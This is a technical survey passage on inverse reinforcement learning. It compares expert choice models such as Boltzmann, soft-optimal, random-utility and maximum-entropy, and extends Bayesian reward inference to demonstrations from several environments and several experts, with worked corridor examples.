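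### The perfect expert

Under this model, any reward that makes some observed action less than optimal has a likelihood of zero.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that remain when the learner knows the expert's whole policy $\pi$. Let $T^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, and $T^a$ the matrix for an expert who takes action $a$ in every state. The policy is optimal if the expert can't gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the expert does, so only the value of the next state matters, and the condition is $T^\pi V^\pi \ge T^a V^\pi$. Substituting $V^\pi = (I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$ gives

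$$(T^\pi - T^a)(I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

with one inequality per state. All of them are linear in $R$. If a reward satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of it.

In environment 1 of the corridors, if only A and B can carry a reward, the rewards only have to satisfy $0.9\,R(A) \ge 0.729\,R(B)$. This holds for an expert who loves A and hates B, and also for one who likes B up to 23 percent more than A. To choose among such rewards, Ng and Russell maximised the gap between the expert's action and the next best, with a penalty on large rewards, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this gap may not exist, because every action may have an equally good alternative.

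The model must also specify how the expert chooses between equally good actions. If the expert picks at random, "left" has a probability of one half under the all-zero reward, so ten "lefts" in a row are 1,024 times less likely under that reward than under "A only".

Mistakes are a bigger problem. After nine "lefts" and one "right", all three candidate rewards from the corridor example have a likelihood of zero. If the rewards can be any numbers, only those that make the two corridors equal in value, so that $R(A) = 0.81\,R(B)$, have a nonzero likelihood. If the expert likes A, the learner would then have to conclude that it likes B even more, even though it chose A nine times out of ten.

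### Planning around one's own mistakes

The Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, a rule called a softmax. This expert can err at any step, but $Q^*$ is the value of an action when all later actions are optimal, so the expert overestimates how well it will act later.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, used a model without this overconfidence. They replaced the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average over what the expert is likely to do:

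$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a'), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

This expert accounts for its own future mistakes and avoids states where they would lose it a lot of reward. The formula is also smooth in the reward, which helps a learner that uses gradient ascent. When the paper was written, it was an open question whether repeated substitution converges over an infinite horizon.

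The soft-optimal expert has no mistakes to foresee, because it values randomness for its own sake. The entropy of a choice, $H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, measures how unpredictable the choice is. It is 0 for a certain choice and $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for a fair coin. In the definition that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use, the expert maximises

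$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big[R(s_t) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big].$$

Suppose the actions in some state have values $Q_a$ and the expert chooses probabilities $p_a$ to maximise $\sum_a p_a\big(Q_a - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p_a\big)$. At the best choice, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, and this requires $Q_a - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p_a$ to be the same number for every action. Call it $V$. Then $p_a = e^{\beta(Q_a - V)}$, and because the probabilities sum to one, $V = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q_a}$. This is also the value of the state, since it is an average of terms that all equal $V$. The soft Bellman equations follow:

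$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{\text{soft}}(s'), \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}.$$

The policy is a softmax again, but of $Q_{\text{soft}}$ instead of $Q^*$.

### An extra option

This difference has no effect in the corridors because the expert has no more choices after the junction. Another example is a junction that leads to two rooms. The first room has one option, worth 1, and the second has two, worth 1 each. The discount factor is 0.9.

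For the Boltzmann-rational expert, either room is worth 1 on arrival and 0.9 at the junction, so it chooses each half the time. For the soft-optimal expert with $\beta = 1$, the first room is worth 1 and the second is worth $\log(2e) = 1 + \log 2 \approx 1.693$. At the junction the difference is $0.9 \log 2$, and the expert takes the second room with probability

$$\frac{2^{0.9}}{1 + 2^{0.9}} \approx 0.65.$$

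This probability does not depend on $\beta$, because the extra value of the second room is $(\log 2)/\beta$ and the softmax multiplies it by $\beta$. Cao and colleagues correctly note that as $\beta$ grows, the soft-optimal expert ends up choosing a true maximiser. But when several actions are equally good, it doesn't choose evenly among them, even in the limit.

If one of the two options in the second room is worth 0 instead of 1, the three experts behave differently from one another at $\beta = 1$. The Boltzmann-rational expert still takes the second room half the time, because it expects to pick the good option. The expert of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues takes it 44 percent of the time, because it may pick the bad one. The soft-optimal expert takes it 57 percent of the time, because even a bad option adds some entropy.

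A learner that assumes the wrong one of these models will infer the wrong reward. For example, if a soft-optimal expert takes the room with two good options 65 percent of the time, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ will infer that those options are worth 1.69 each.

Rawat and Rust favour the soft-optimal model. They say the Boltzmann rule has a "label bias", meaning that it gives higher probability to paths with fewer branches. The two-room example has three equally good routes. The Boltzmann-rational expert takes the route through the first room with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25. For the soft-optimal expert, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.33. Whether the Boltzmann split is a bias depends on the expert. Someone who compares complete routes on a map might well choose evenly among the three, while someone who decides at each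 junction might not.

A related weakness of the soft-optimal model is that its predictions depend on how the modeller lists the actions. If the first room has two buttons that do the same thing and the modeller counts them as two actions, the expert becomes indifferent between the rooms. Listing the same button ten times would make the expert prefer the first room. Duplicate buttons don't affect the Boltzmann-rational expert's choice of room, but they do affect which option it takes inside.

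### Entropy as caution

The entropy bonus can be justified by what a learner may reasonably assume, without claiming that the expert enjoys randomness. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) derived the same policy this way in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent on motorways. Any policy whose average feature totals match the expert's then earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the weights. Usually many policies match, so they chose the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the entropy of each action given only what the expert knows at the time. The solution is the soft-optimal policy, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match. They also proved that this policy minimises the worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss, among all predictions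 consistent with the features.

Maximum causal entropy was tested on a simulated helicopter, using five 100-step demonstrations from a good hovering controller with added noise. A method that looked for a cost function under which the demonstrations were optimal did poorly, because no such function existed. The controller based on maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations.

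### Choosing whole trajectories

Two years earlier, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had applied the softmax to whole trajectories instead of single actions. For a trajectory $\tau$ that starts in $s_0$,

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\; e^{\beta \sum_t R(s_t)},$$

where $Z$ is a single constant for all trajectories. A discounted version puts $\gamma^t$ in front of each reward. They developed the model for navigation and driving, where a turn nearly always leads where the driver expects.

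When the dynamics are deterministic, this model is almost the same as the soft-optimal model. The three routes in the two-room example are equally good, so each has a probability of one third, and the expert takes the second room with probability 0.67, compared with 0.65 under the soft-optimal model. The difference arises because the soft-optimal expert discounts the entropy of later choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) discounts the entropy in both models, and the two then agree exactly.

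When outcomes are random, the models differ much more. Suppose one action is worth 1 for certain, after discounting, and another is worth 2 or 0 with equal probability. The expected values are equal, so the soft-optimal expert chooses each action half the time. The trajectory-level model gives each action the total weight of the trajectories that begin with it. At $\beta = 1$, the safe action has weight $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and the gamble has weight $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^0 \approx 4.19$, so the expert gambles 61 percent of the time. At $\beta = 5$ it gambles 99 percent of the time. Increasing $\beta$ is supposed to make the expert more rational, but in this model it makes the expert favor the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

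Gleave and Toyer explain this bias by splitting a trajectory's entropy into the entropy of the expert's actions and the entropy of the environment's transitions. An expert who maximises the total is rewarded for randomness in the environment as well as for variety in its own actions. Causal entropy includes only the entropy of the actions, and they recommend using it whenever transitions are random.

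The formula can also give trajectory probabilities that no policy could produce. At $\beta = 1$, the expert wins in 88 percent of the trajectories in which it gambles, although the coin is fair. Cao and colleagues start by requiring the transitions to follow the true dynamics. The formula can then hold only for an expert who picks each action by its immediate reward, and they conclude that many methods tacitly assume a short-sighted expert.

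### Payoffs that the observer can't see

Economists already had a softmax model of sequential choice in 1987, when John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to Markov decision processes. Rust's expert sometimes takes different actions in the same state because it knows something the observer doesn't, not because it makes mistakes or likes randomness. For example, a commuter who usually drives may take the train one morning because of a sore knee, which a record of weather and traffic won't show.

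In this model, each action $a$ has a payoff shock $\varepsilon(a)$, which the expert sees before choosing. The expert takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $Q$ includes the value of choosing well after seeing future shocks. The shocks are independent across actions and redrawn at every step. They follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme-value) distribution, shifted to have mean zero. Without the shift, $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$.

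The softmax follows from this distribution in a few lines. With the scale of the shocks set to 1, the payoff of action $a$ is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{Q_a}e^{-x})$. All the payoffs are below $x$ with the product of these probabilities, which is $\exp(-Se^{-x})$ with $S = \sum_b e^{Q_b}$. This is the same distribution moved up by $\log S$, so the best payoff has mean $\log S$, which is exactly the soft value of the state. The probability that action $a$ is the best comes from integrating over the payoff $x$ it might have, with all the others below it:

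$$\int e^{Q_a}e^{-x}\exp(-Se^{-x})\,dx = \frac{e^{Q_a}}{S}.$$

If the shocks have scale $\sigma$, the same steps give the soft Bellman equations with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. The random-utility expert and the soft-optimal expert therefore have the same policy in every environment. The entropy bonus in the soft-optimal model equals the average shock the expert collects in the random-utility model.

This gives a natural reason for preferring the second room. With two options, the expert can wait and see which one suits it better that day, and at $\beta = 1$ this is worth $\log 2$. Rawat and Rust prefer this explanation because they see no obvious reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention a third explanation, from Matějka and McKay, in which getting information about the options takes effort and entropy measures that effort. This also gives softmax probabilities,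 but only for a single choice.

The reason for the expert's randomness matters if the learner takes over from the expert. Under the Boltzmann model, the randomness consists of mistakes, so a learner that knew the reward could do better than the expert by always taking the best action. Under the random-utility model, what look like mistakes in the demonstrations are good responses to the shocks. In the second room at $\beta = 1$, the expert earns an average of 1.69, while a learner that knows $R$ perfectly but can't see the shocks earns only 1.

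The table shows what each model predicts at $\beta = 1$ for the two-room example with equal options and for the choice between the gamble and the safe action.

| Choice model | Where the randomness comes from | Probability of the second room | Probability of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with ties broken evenly | Ties only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boltzmann-rational | Mistakes the expert doesn't foresee | 0.50 | 0.50 |
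| Boltzmann with averaged future values | Mistakes the expert foresees | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft-optimal | A bonus for entropy | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Random-utility | Payoffs the observer can't see | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Trajectory-level | A softmax over whole trajectories | 0.67 | 0.61 |

### A prior on the expert's policy

Instead of committing to one rule, a learner can be uncertain about how the expert acts. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior $\psi(\pi \mid R)$ on the expert's policy, given the reward, and average over it:

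$$P(D \mid R) = \int \prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\; d\psi(\pi \mid R).$$

If the prior puts all its weight on one policy, this reduces to one of the rules above. The experiments used Boltzmann policies with an unknown $\beta$. On random MDPs and mazes with simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, policies based on the inferred rewards outperformed the demonstrators, even those close to optimal.

They also ran Ramachandran and Amir's method, which barely improved on its starting point, and they blamed its restrictive prior. A more likely cause is that the acceptance ratio they give for that method omits the denominator, a sum over actions, which their own method includes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the Boltzmann model performs with the denominator included.

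In a second paper, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf called the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify" and replaced it with a prior on how good the expert is. Their learner first infers the expert's policy from the demonstrations, without reference to rewards. It then assumes that the policy's value is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible in every state, and treats all rewards consistent with this as equally probable (or weights them by a prior). It then averages over $\varepsilon$, with small $\varepsilon$ more probable than large.

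In the corridors, this model gives a very different result from the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the learner has watched so many trips that it is certain the expert always goes left. This policy loses nothing under "A only" or "both", and 0.729 under "B only". If $\varepsilon$ has an exponential prior with rate 5, the probability of "B only" falls to 0.009, and the other two rewards have 0.496 each. Watching more trips won't separate those two. The Boltzmann learner could separate them because it expected mistakes that lose little reward to be common. A prior on the total shortfall doesn't specify which mistakes are more common, so the learner can't conclude anything from their absence.

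### Strong preferences or a careful expert

For the Boltzmann-rational expert, scaling all the rewards has the same effect as scaling $\beta$, because only the product $\beta Q^*$ matters. The same holds for the soft-optimal expert. With $W = \beta V_{\text{soft}}$, the soft Bellman equations become

$$W(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\Big(\beta R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s')\Big),$$

where $\beta$ and $R$ appear only as a product.

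A careful expert with mild preferences therefore behaves identically to a careless expert with strong ones. The learner can ignore this ambiguity when finding the best policy or predicting what this expert will do, since knowing the product is enough for both. The ambiguity matters when the learner compares two people, or weighs the inferred reward against something measured in other units, such as the effort of asking for another demonstration.

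Many papers fix $\beta$. A learner that infers $\beta$ needs a prior that limits the scale of the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used rewards between 0 and 1 and gave $\beta$ a prior density of $e^{-\beta}$. Their published algorithm seems to contain an error. It draws candidates from the prior, so it should accept or reject them by the likelihood alone, but it also divides by the prior density. This cancels the prior on $\beta$ and makes all values, however large, equally probable in advance. If some range of rewards makes every observed action strictly the best, the likelihood approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows, and no valid posterior exists.

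Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf later required the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which they describe as clearly separating the reward from $\beta$. This constraint does not fully separate them, because adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change behaviour. With two states, the rewards $(1, 0)$ and $\beta = 5$ give the same behaviour as $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $\beta = 10$, and both pairs of rewards sum to one. To separate the reward from $\beta$ fully, a learner has to fix both the level and the spread of the rewards, for example by setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1.

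The three corridor rewards meet this condition, so they can illustrate the effect of uncertainty about $\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 5 or 50. After ten "lefts", the odds of "A only" against "both" are 1.8 to 1, compared with 31 to 1 when $\beta$ was known to be 5. The odds are lower because a careful expert who likes both places would also have gone left every time. One "right" among the ten would raise the probability that $\beta$ is 5 to 99 percent, so the expert's mistakes allow the learner to estimate how careful the expert is.

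### What the models take for granted

These models share several premises, except that the perfect expert has no finite $\beta$ and the shortfall prior has no $\beta$ at all. Most papers also treat the discount factor as known.

- The learner knows the dynamics. It can then compute what each candidate reward would lead the expert to do, including in places the expert never visited. Some newer methods work from recorded transitions without estimating the dynamics, but they need good coverage of states and actions.
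- The expert's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, a premise that economists call rational expectations. It lets the learner use one set of transition probabilities for both the world and the expert's plans, and leaves only the reward to infer. The inference can also run the other way. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that took the reward as known, since a server wants to win, and inferred the players' beliefs about where to serve.
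- The expert's policy is stationary. The learner can then treat two visits to the same state as two samples of the same choice. If the expert has a deadline, the learner can preserve this by making the time left part of the state, but it will then have fewer visits to each state.
- Given the state, choices are independent. This is why the likelihood is a product. In the random-utility model it requires new shocks at every step, so five days of taking the train because of one sore knee would count as five separate pieces of evidence that the commuter likes trains. Rawat and Rust call this restriction and the Gumbel distribution choices made for ease of computation, and note that sampling methods can relax both.
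- One $\beta$ applies everywhere. This puts all the inferred rewards on a common scale, so that a choice made 90 percent of the time in one state indicates a larger difference in value than a choice made 60 percent of the time in another. If every state had its own unknown $\beta$, then in a state with two actions the learner could find out which action was better but not by how much.

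## The likelihood for several environments

Someone who drives the same route in summer and in winter gives the learner two sets of demonstrations. If the driver wants the same things all year, a single reward has to explain both sets, which rules out many rewards that would explain only one.

### One reward, several sets of Q-values

Suppose the learner has demonstrations $D_1,\dots,D_M$ from $M$ environments with dynamics $T_1,\dots,T_M$. For each candidate reward it solves the Bellman equation once per environment:

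$$Q^*_m(s,a;R) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_m(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*_m(s',a';R).$$

The same $R$ appears in all $M$ equations, but the Q-values differ between environments. In the corridors, under "both", going left has a Q-value of 0.9 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2.

Once the reward and the dynamics are fixed, the expert's actions in one environment give no further information about its actions in another. The demonstrations are then conditionally independent, so their probabilities multiply:

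$$P(D_1,\dots,D_M \mid R) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(D_m \mid R, T_m).$$

Each factor is the likelihood for a single environment. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the posterior is therefore

$$P(R \mid D_1,\dots,D_M) \propto P(R)\prod_{m=1}^{M}\ \prod_{(s,a)\in D_m} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_m(s,a;R)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_m(s,b;R)}}.$$

Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis give this formula in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner can also apply it one environment at a time, using the posterior from each as the prior for the next.

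We can treat the $M$ environments as one large Markov decision process whose states are pairs $(m,s)$ and whose actions never change $m$. The formula is then the ordinary single-environment posterior with the constraint that $R(m,s)$ is the same for every $m$. If we drop the constraint and give each environment its own independent prior, the problem splits into $M$ unrelated ones, and we learn nothing about the summer reward from the winter trips. PolicyWalk and the theorem about planning with the mean reward still apply, because they hold for the large process too.

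Conditional independence can fail, such as when an expert improves with practice and acts more reliably in the second environment than in the first. If the learner picks each new environment based on the earlier demonstrations, the formula still holds, because given those demonstrations the pick is equally probable under every reward. But if the expert picks the environments, the likelihood needs an extra factor for that choice, because it is evidence about the reward. A driver who always chooses the coast road, for example, probably likes something about it.

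### What has to stay the same

Nakata and Arai (2019), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Demonstrations of an Expert in Multiple Dynamics*, proposed Bayesian inference for this setting and developed it further over the next two years. In their model, the environments share their states, actions and discount factor, and only the transition probabilities vary. A maze with a new wall fits this model because it has the same squares as before, and the wall only changes the transitions, so that a step into it leaves the agent where it was.

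Nakata's Japanese thesis, 中田 (2021), *複数のマルコフ決定過程における逆強化学習に関する研究*, uses the example of braking a car. The same pressure on the pedal slows a heavy car less than a light one, and slows any car less on a slippery road. Weight belongs to the agent and friction to its surroundings, but a change in $T_m$ can represent either. Nakata describes friction as something the agent cannot observe, which is a problem because the likelihood assumes that the expert plans with the correct $T_m$. If a driver doesn't know that the road is icy and brakes as if it were dry, a learner that uses the icy dynamics could conclude that the driver likes to stop late.

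Some of the parts assumed to be shared can differ between environments. Rolland and colleagues allow different discount factors. If the reward depends only on the state, the actions can also differ, because the sum in each denominator runs only over the actions available in that environment. The states can differ too if the reward is a weighted sum of features that have the same meaning in every environment. Nakata mentions video game levels, which have different layouts although the player always wants to collect coins and reach the goal.

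Most authors also use one $\beta$ for all environments. Suppose that only A and B can carry a reward in the corridors. At the junction, the log-odds of going left in environment 1 are $\beta\,(0.9\,R(A) - 0.729\,R(B))$, and the log-odds of going right in environment 2 are $\beta \cdot 0.729\,R(B)$. Because $\beta$ is the same in both environments, a learner that knows both log-odds can divide one by the other to cancel $\beta$ and find the ratio of $R(A)$ to $R(B)$. If the expert goes left 70 percent of the time in environment 1 and right 97.5 percent of the time in environment 2, A and B are worth the same.

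This division works only if $\beta$ is the same in both environments. If the expert's $\beta$ is twice as high in environment 2, the same percentages mean that A is worth 19 percent more than B, and if it is half as high, A is worth about 10 percent less. A learner that gives each environment its own $\beta$ therefore needs a prior that keeps the values close together. Buening and colleagues use a single $\beta$ but note that a sampler can infer it along with the reward.

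### Rewards for states or for actions

When Buening and colleagues restrict the reward to states, their reason is that the meaning of an action changes with the dynamics. There is a second reason, which is easy to show with a small calculation. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and define

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_b \pi(b \mid s)}.$$

In every state, the most probable action has a reward of 0 and any less probable action has a negative reward. The best possible return from every state is therefore 0, whatever the dynamics. This makes $Q^*(s,a)$ equal to $R(s,a)$, and the softmax of $\beta R(s,a)$ is exactly $\pi$.

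If rewards can depend on actions, a learner can explain any behaviour in a single environment with a reward for taking the actions the expert takes. This reward predicts the same policy in every other environment, so a learner that adopts it has only copied the expert.

In environment 1 of the corridors, an expert who likes turning left would produce ten "lefts" as readily as one who wants A. The two preferences predict different actions in environment 2. If the expert goes right there, a reward for turning left has a much lower joint likelihood than a reward for reaching A. Several environments can therefore help tell these rewards apart, but only if the expert's behaviour changes between them. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state excludes a reward for turning left in advance.

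A state-only reward can't express effort, such as the fuel a driver burns by accelerating, unless the state includes the fuel level. Nakata chose state-only rewards because they are thought to transfer better, but notes that the sampler also works with action-dependent ones. With action-dependent rewards, the bound on the number of sampling steps grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs instead of the number of states.

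### The corridors in both environments

After the expert went left ten times in environment 1, a learner with $\beta = 5$ assigned probability 0.969 to "A only". Now suppose the same expert makes ten trips in environment 2, where a wall closes off A, and goes right every time.

Under "A only", neither direction leads to a reward, so the expert goes right with probability 0.5. Under "both" and "B only", going right is worth 0.729 and going left is worth 0, so the probability of "right" is $e^{3.645}/(e^{3.645}+1) \approx 0.975$. The joint likelihood is $0.989^{10} \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.0009$ for "A only" and $0.702^{10} \times 0.975^{10} \approx 0.022$ for "both".

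| Reward | Posterior after ten "lefts" in environment 1 | After ten "rights" in environment 2 alone | After all twenty trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.969 | below 0.001 | 0.038 |
| both | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.962 |
| B only | below 0.001 | 0.500 | below 0.001 |

Neither environment points to "both" by itself. The first eliminates "B only" and the second eliminates "A only".

Each "right" in environment 2 multiplies the odds of "both" against "A only" by 1.95, so "both" becomes the more probable hypothesis at the sixth. A "left" would multiply the odds in favour of "A only" by almost 20, because an expert who likes B would rarely walk into a dead end.

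The second environment also corrects an error. A careful expert who likes both places, with a $\beta$ of 50, would almost certainly make these twenty trips. The first ten misled a learner that wrongly assumed a $\beta$ of 5, but with the same $\beta$ it reaches the right answer after all twenty. If it instead starts with equal probabilities on 5 and 50, it ends with a probability of 0.998 on "both" and 0.98 on a $\beta$ of 50.

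### Planning in many environments at once

Computing the posterior takes more work when there are more environments. With $M$ environments, PolicyWalk must check $M$ policies at each step and solve up to $M$ planning problems.

The thesis contains a proof that this extended sampler needs no more steps, in order of magnitude, than the original, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of observations. Ramachandran and Amir's proof mistakenly used the number of states instead of the number of observations, and the new proof corrects this. It still relies on their flawed argument that small rewards do no harm, and the rewards have to shrink further with each new environment.

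Nakata and Arai (2020), in *Mini-batch Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Dynamics*, reduced the cost of each step. Their posterior is $\frac{1}{Z'}\exp\big(\beta\sum_m\sum_{(s,a)\in D_m} Q^*_m(s,a;R)\big)P(R)$, which omits the sum over actions just as Ramachandran and Amir's does, but the idea behind their sampler works equally well with the full likelihood. Let $\Delta_m$ be the change in the log-likelihood of environment $m$ when the reward changes from $R$ to $\tilde R$. The exact sampler draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and accepts the change if

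$$\frac{1}{M}\log\frac{u\,P(R)}{P(\tilde R)} < \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta_m.$$

The right-hand side is an average over all the environments. Nakata and Arai estimate it from a new random batch of $N$ environments at each step, so the sampler plans in at most $N$ environments per step instead of $M$.

The estimate is right on average, but the decision to accept or reject isn't a linear function of it, so the sampler can converge to the wrong distribution. The error is large in the corridor example. Suppose that the learner has seen all twenty trips, uses batches of one environment, and proposes each of the other two rewards equally often. A proposal to move from "A only" to "both" almost always succeeds if the batch is environment 2 and almost always fails if it is environment 1. The opposite is true of a proposal to move back. The sampler therefore accepts about half the proposals in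 each direction. In the long run it spends 42 percent of its time at "both", 33 percent at "A only" and 25 percent at "B only". The correct figures are 96, 4 and almost 0.

These jumps are much larger than those in Nakata and Arai's sampler, which changes the reward by one small grid step at a time. When every $M\Delta_m$ is close to zero, the probability of accepting a move and the probability of accepting its reverse differ by the average of the estimated log-ratio, which is the correct amount. The approximation should therefore hold if the steps are small enough, and the more the environments disagree, the smaller the steps have to be.

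Nakata and Arai tested the method in a gridworld with wind. Each square had its own wind direction (up, down, left, right or none), and 30 percent of the time the wind moved the agent regardless of its action. The expert received a reward of 1 in one corner and nothing elsewhere. They could create any number of environments by redrawing the winds. They scored each reward estimate by how much true reward its policy lost compared with the expert's in 100 environments with random winds. They repeated each experiment ten times. With demonstrations from eight environments, batches of one, two, four and eight gave about the same loss.

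They then kept the batch size at one and varied the number of environments with demonstrations. They write that the loss "decreases as the number of environments for reward estimation decreases", but the second "decreases" is almost certainly a slip for "increases". As written, the sentence would mean that extra environments do harm, which contradicts their recommendation in the introduction to collect demonstrations in several environments even if each provides only a few. In the thesis, Nakata also reports that the same kind of experiment confirmed that, with a fixed batch size, the estimated reward improves as the number of environments grows.

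### A shared reward network

All these samplers solve planning problems exactly, which is possible only with a modest number of states. For robots and other continuous systems, Buening and colleagues drop the prior and look for the one reward that maximises the joint likelihood,

$$\max_\theta \sum_{m} \log P(D_m \mid \theta, T_m),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of a neural network that computes the reward. The learner then has a single estimate and no posterior. To find it, they extend adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018.

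AIRL trains two things against each other. A policy tries to act like the expert, and a classifier, called the discriminator, tries to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The extension, AIRL-ME, has one policy $\pi_i$ and one discriminator $D_i$ for each environment. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step from $s$ to $s'$ came from the expert as

$$D_i(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f_i(s,s')}}{e^{f_i(s,s')} + \pi_i(a \mid s)}, \qquad f_i(s,s') = g_\theta(s) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

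The reward network $g_\theta$ is the same in every environment, while each environment has its own shaping term $h_i$.

The soft-optimal model explains this division. With $\beta = 1$, a soft-optimal expert takes action $a$ with log-probability $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)$. If the transitions are deterministic, this equals

$$R(s) + \gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s') - V_{\text{soft}}(s).$$

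When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so $f_i$ must equal $\log \pi_i$. Setting $g_\theta = R$ and $h_i = V_{\text{soft}}$ achieves this. The value of a state depends on what the expert can reach from it, which changes with the dynamics, so each environment needs its own $h_i$. With random transitions, the match is only approximate, because $f_i$ depends on the state the agent reaches and $\log\pi_i$ doesn't.

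The learner trains each policy on the reward $\log D_i - \log(1-D_i)$, which simplifies to $f_i - \log\pi_i$. The second term is the entropy bonus of the soft-optimal expert. After training, the learner discards the policies and shaping terms and keeps $g_\theta$.

Buening and colleagues found AIRL and other maximum-entropy methods unstable, so they smoothed the rewards by averaging them over the last ten rounds of training. Nakata had already built a similar method in the thesis and tested it on a simulated industrial plant, where the expert's task was to raise the temperature and pressure under four supply conditions. Policies trained across all four transferred to new conditions more often than policies trained by ordinary AIRL.

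### When the experts may want different things

So far, every demonstration has come from experts with the same reward. If the twenty corridor trips came from two people, one in each environment, the joint likelihood would still give "both" a probability of 0.962. But the first person might want only A and the second only B. Two such people would produce the twenty trips with a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.022 for two people who like both places.

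A learner that is unsure which assumption holds can compare them by averaging the likelihood over the prior, once with a single shared reward and once with an independent reward for each person. At $\beta = 5$, the trips favour independent rewards by about 20 to 1. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 5 or 50, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1, since two careful people who like both places would also act this way. Even a highly concentrated posterior for the shared reward can't show which assumption fits better, because it compares rewards only under the assumption that everyone has the same one.

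Independent rewards go too far the other way if the experts are similar. The hierarchical model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf lies in between. Expert $m$ has a reward $R_m$ drawn from a distribution $\psi$, which describes the tastes of the whole population. The learner doesn't know $\psi$ and has a prior $\eta$ over what it might be:

$$P(R_1,\dots,R_M \mid D_1,\dots,D_M) \propto \int \prod_{m=1}^{M} \psi(R_m)\,P(D_m \mid R_m)\; d\eta(\psi).$$

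If the learner knew $\psi$, the product would split and each expert would be a separate problem. Because $\psi$ is unknown, each demonstration gives the learner information about $\psi$, and so a little about the other experts. Full pooling is the special case in which the learner is certain that $\psi$ puts all its weight on one reward.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the model on random MDPs. For each task, they drew a different reward and simulated one 50-step demonstration by a Boltzmann-rational expert. The hierarchical model lost less reward than their earlier model, which pools the demonstrations by assuming they all share one reward. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the earlier model slowly got worse. Because the rewards differed by design, the test can't show how much pooling helps when the demonstrations do share a reward.

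Pooling is right when one person acts in all the environments, or when the experts are copies of the same program. It uses every demonstration to estimate one reward, and two environments can be enough, as the corridors show. The hierarchical model is better for a group of people with similar but not identical preferences, especially if the learner will have to act for each of them. It needs demonstrations from quite a few experts, because two or three give little evidence of how much preferences vary. If the experts fall into distinct groups, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim) uses a Dirichlet process mixture, a prior that sorts demonstrations into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. *Estimating Multiple Rewards Using Multiple Environmental Trajectories in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Igarashi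 and Yamauchi) applies the same idea to Nakata and Arai's model, so that both the rewards and the environments can vary.

*Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) approximates the hierarchical approach with less computation. It fits separate reward weights $\theta_i$ for each task by maximum causal entropy, with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_i - \bar\theta\rVert^2$ for deviating from the average $\bar\theta$. The tasks are independent when $\lambda = 0$ and pooled when $\lambda$ is very large.

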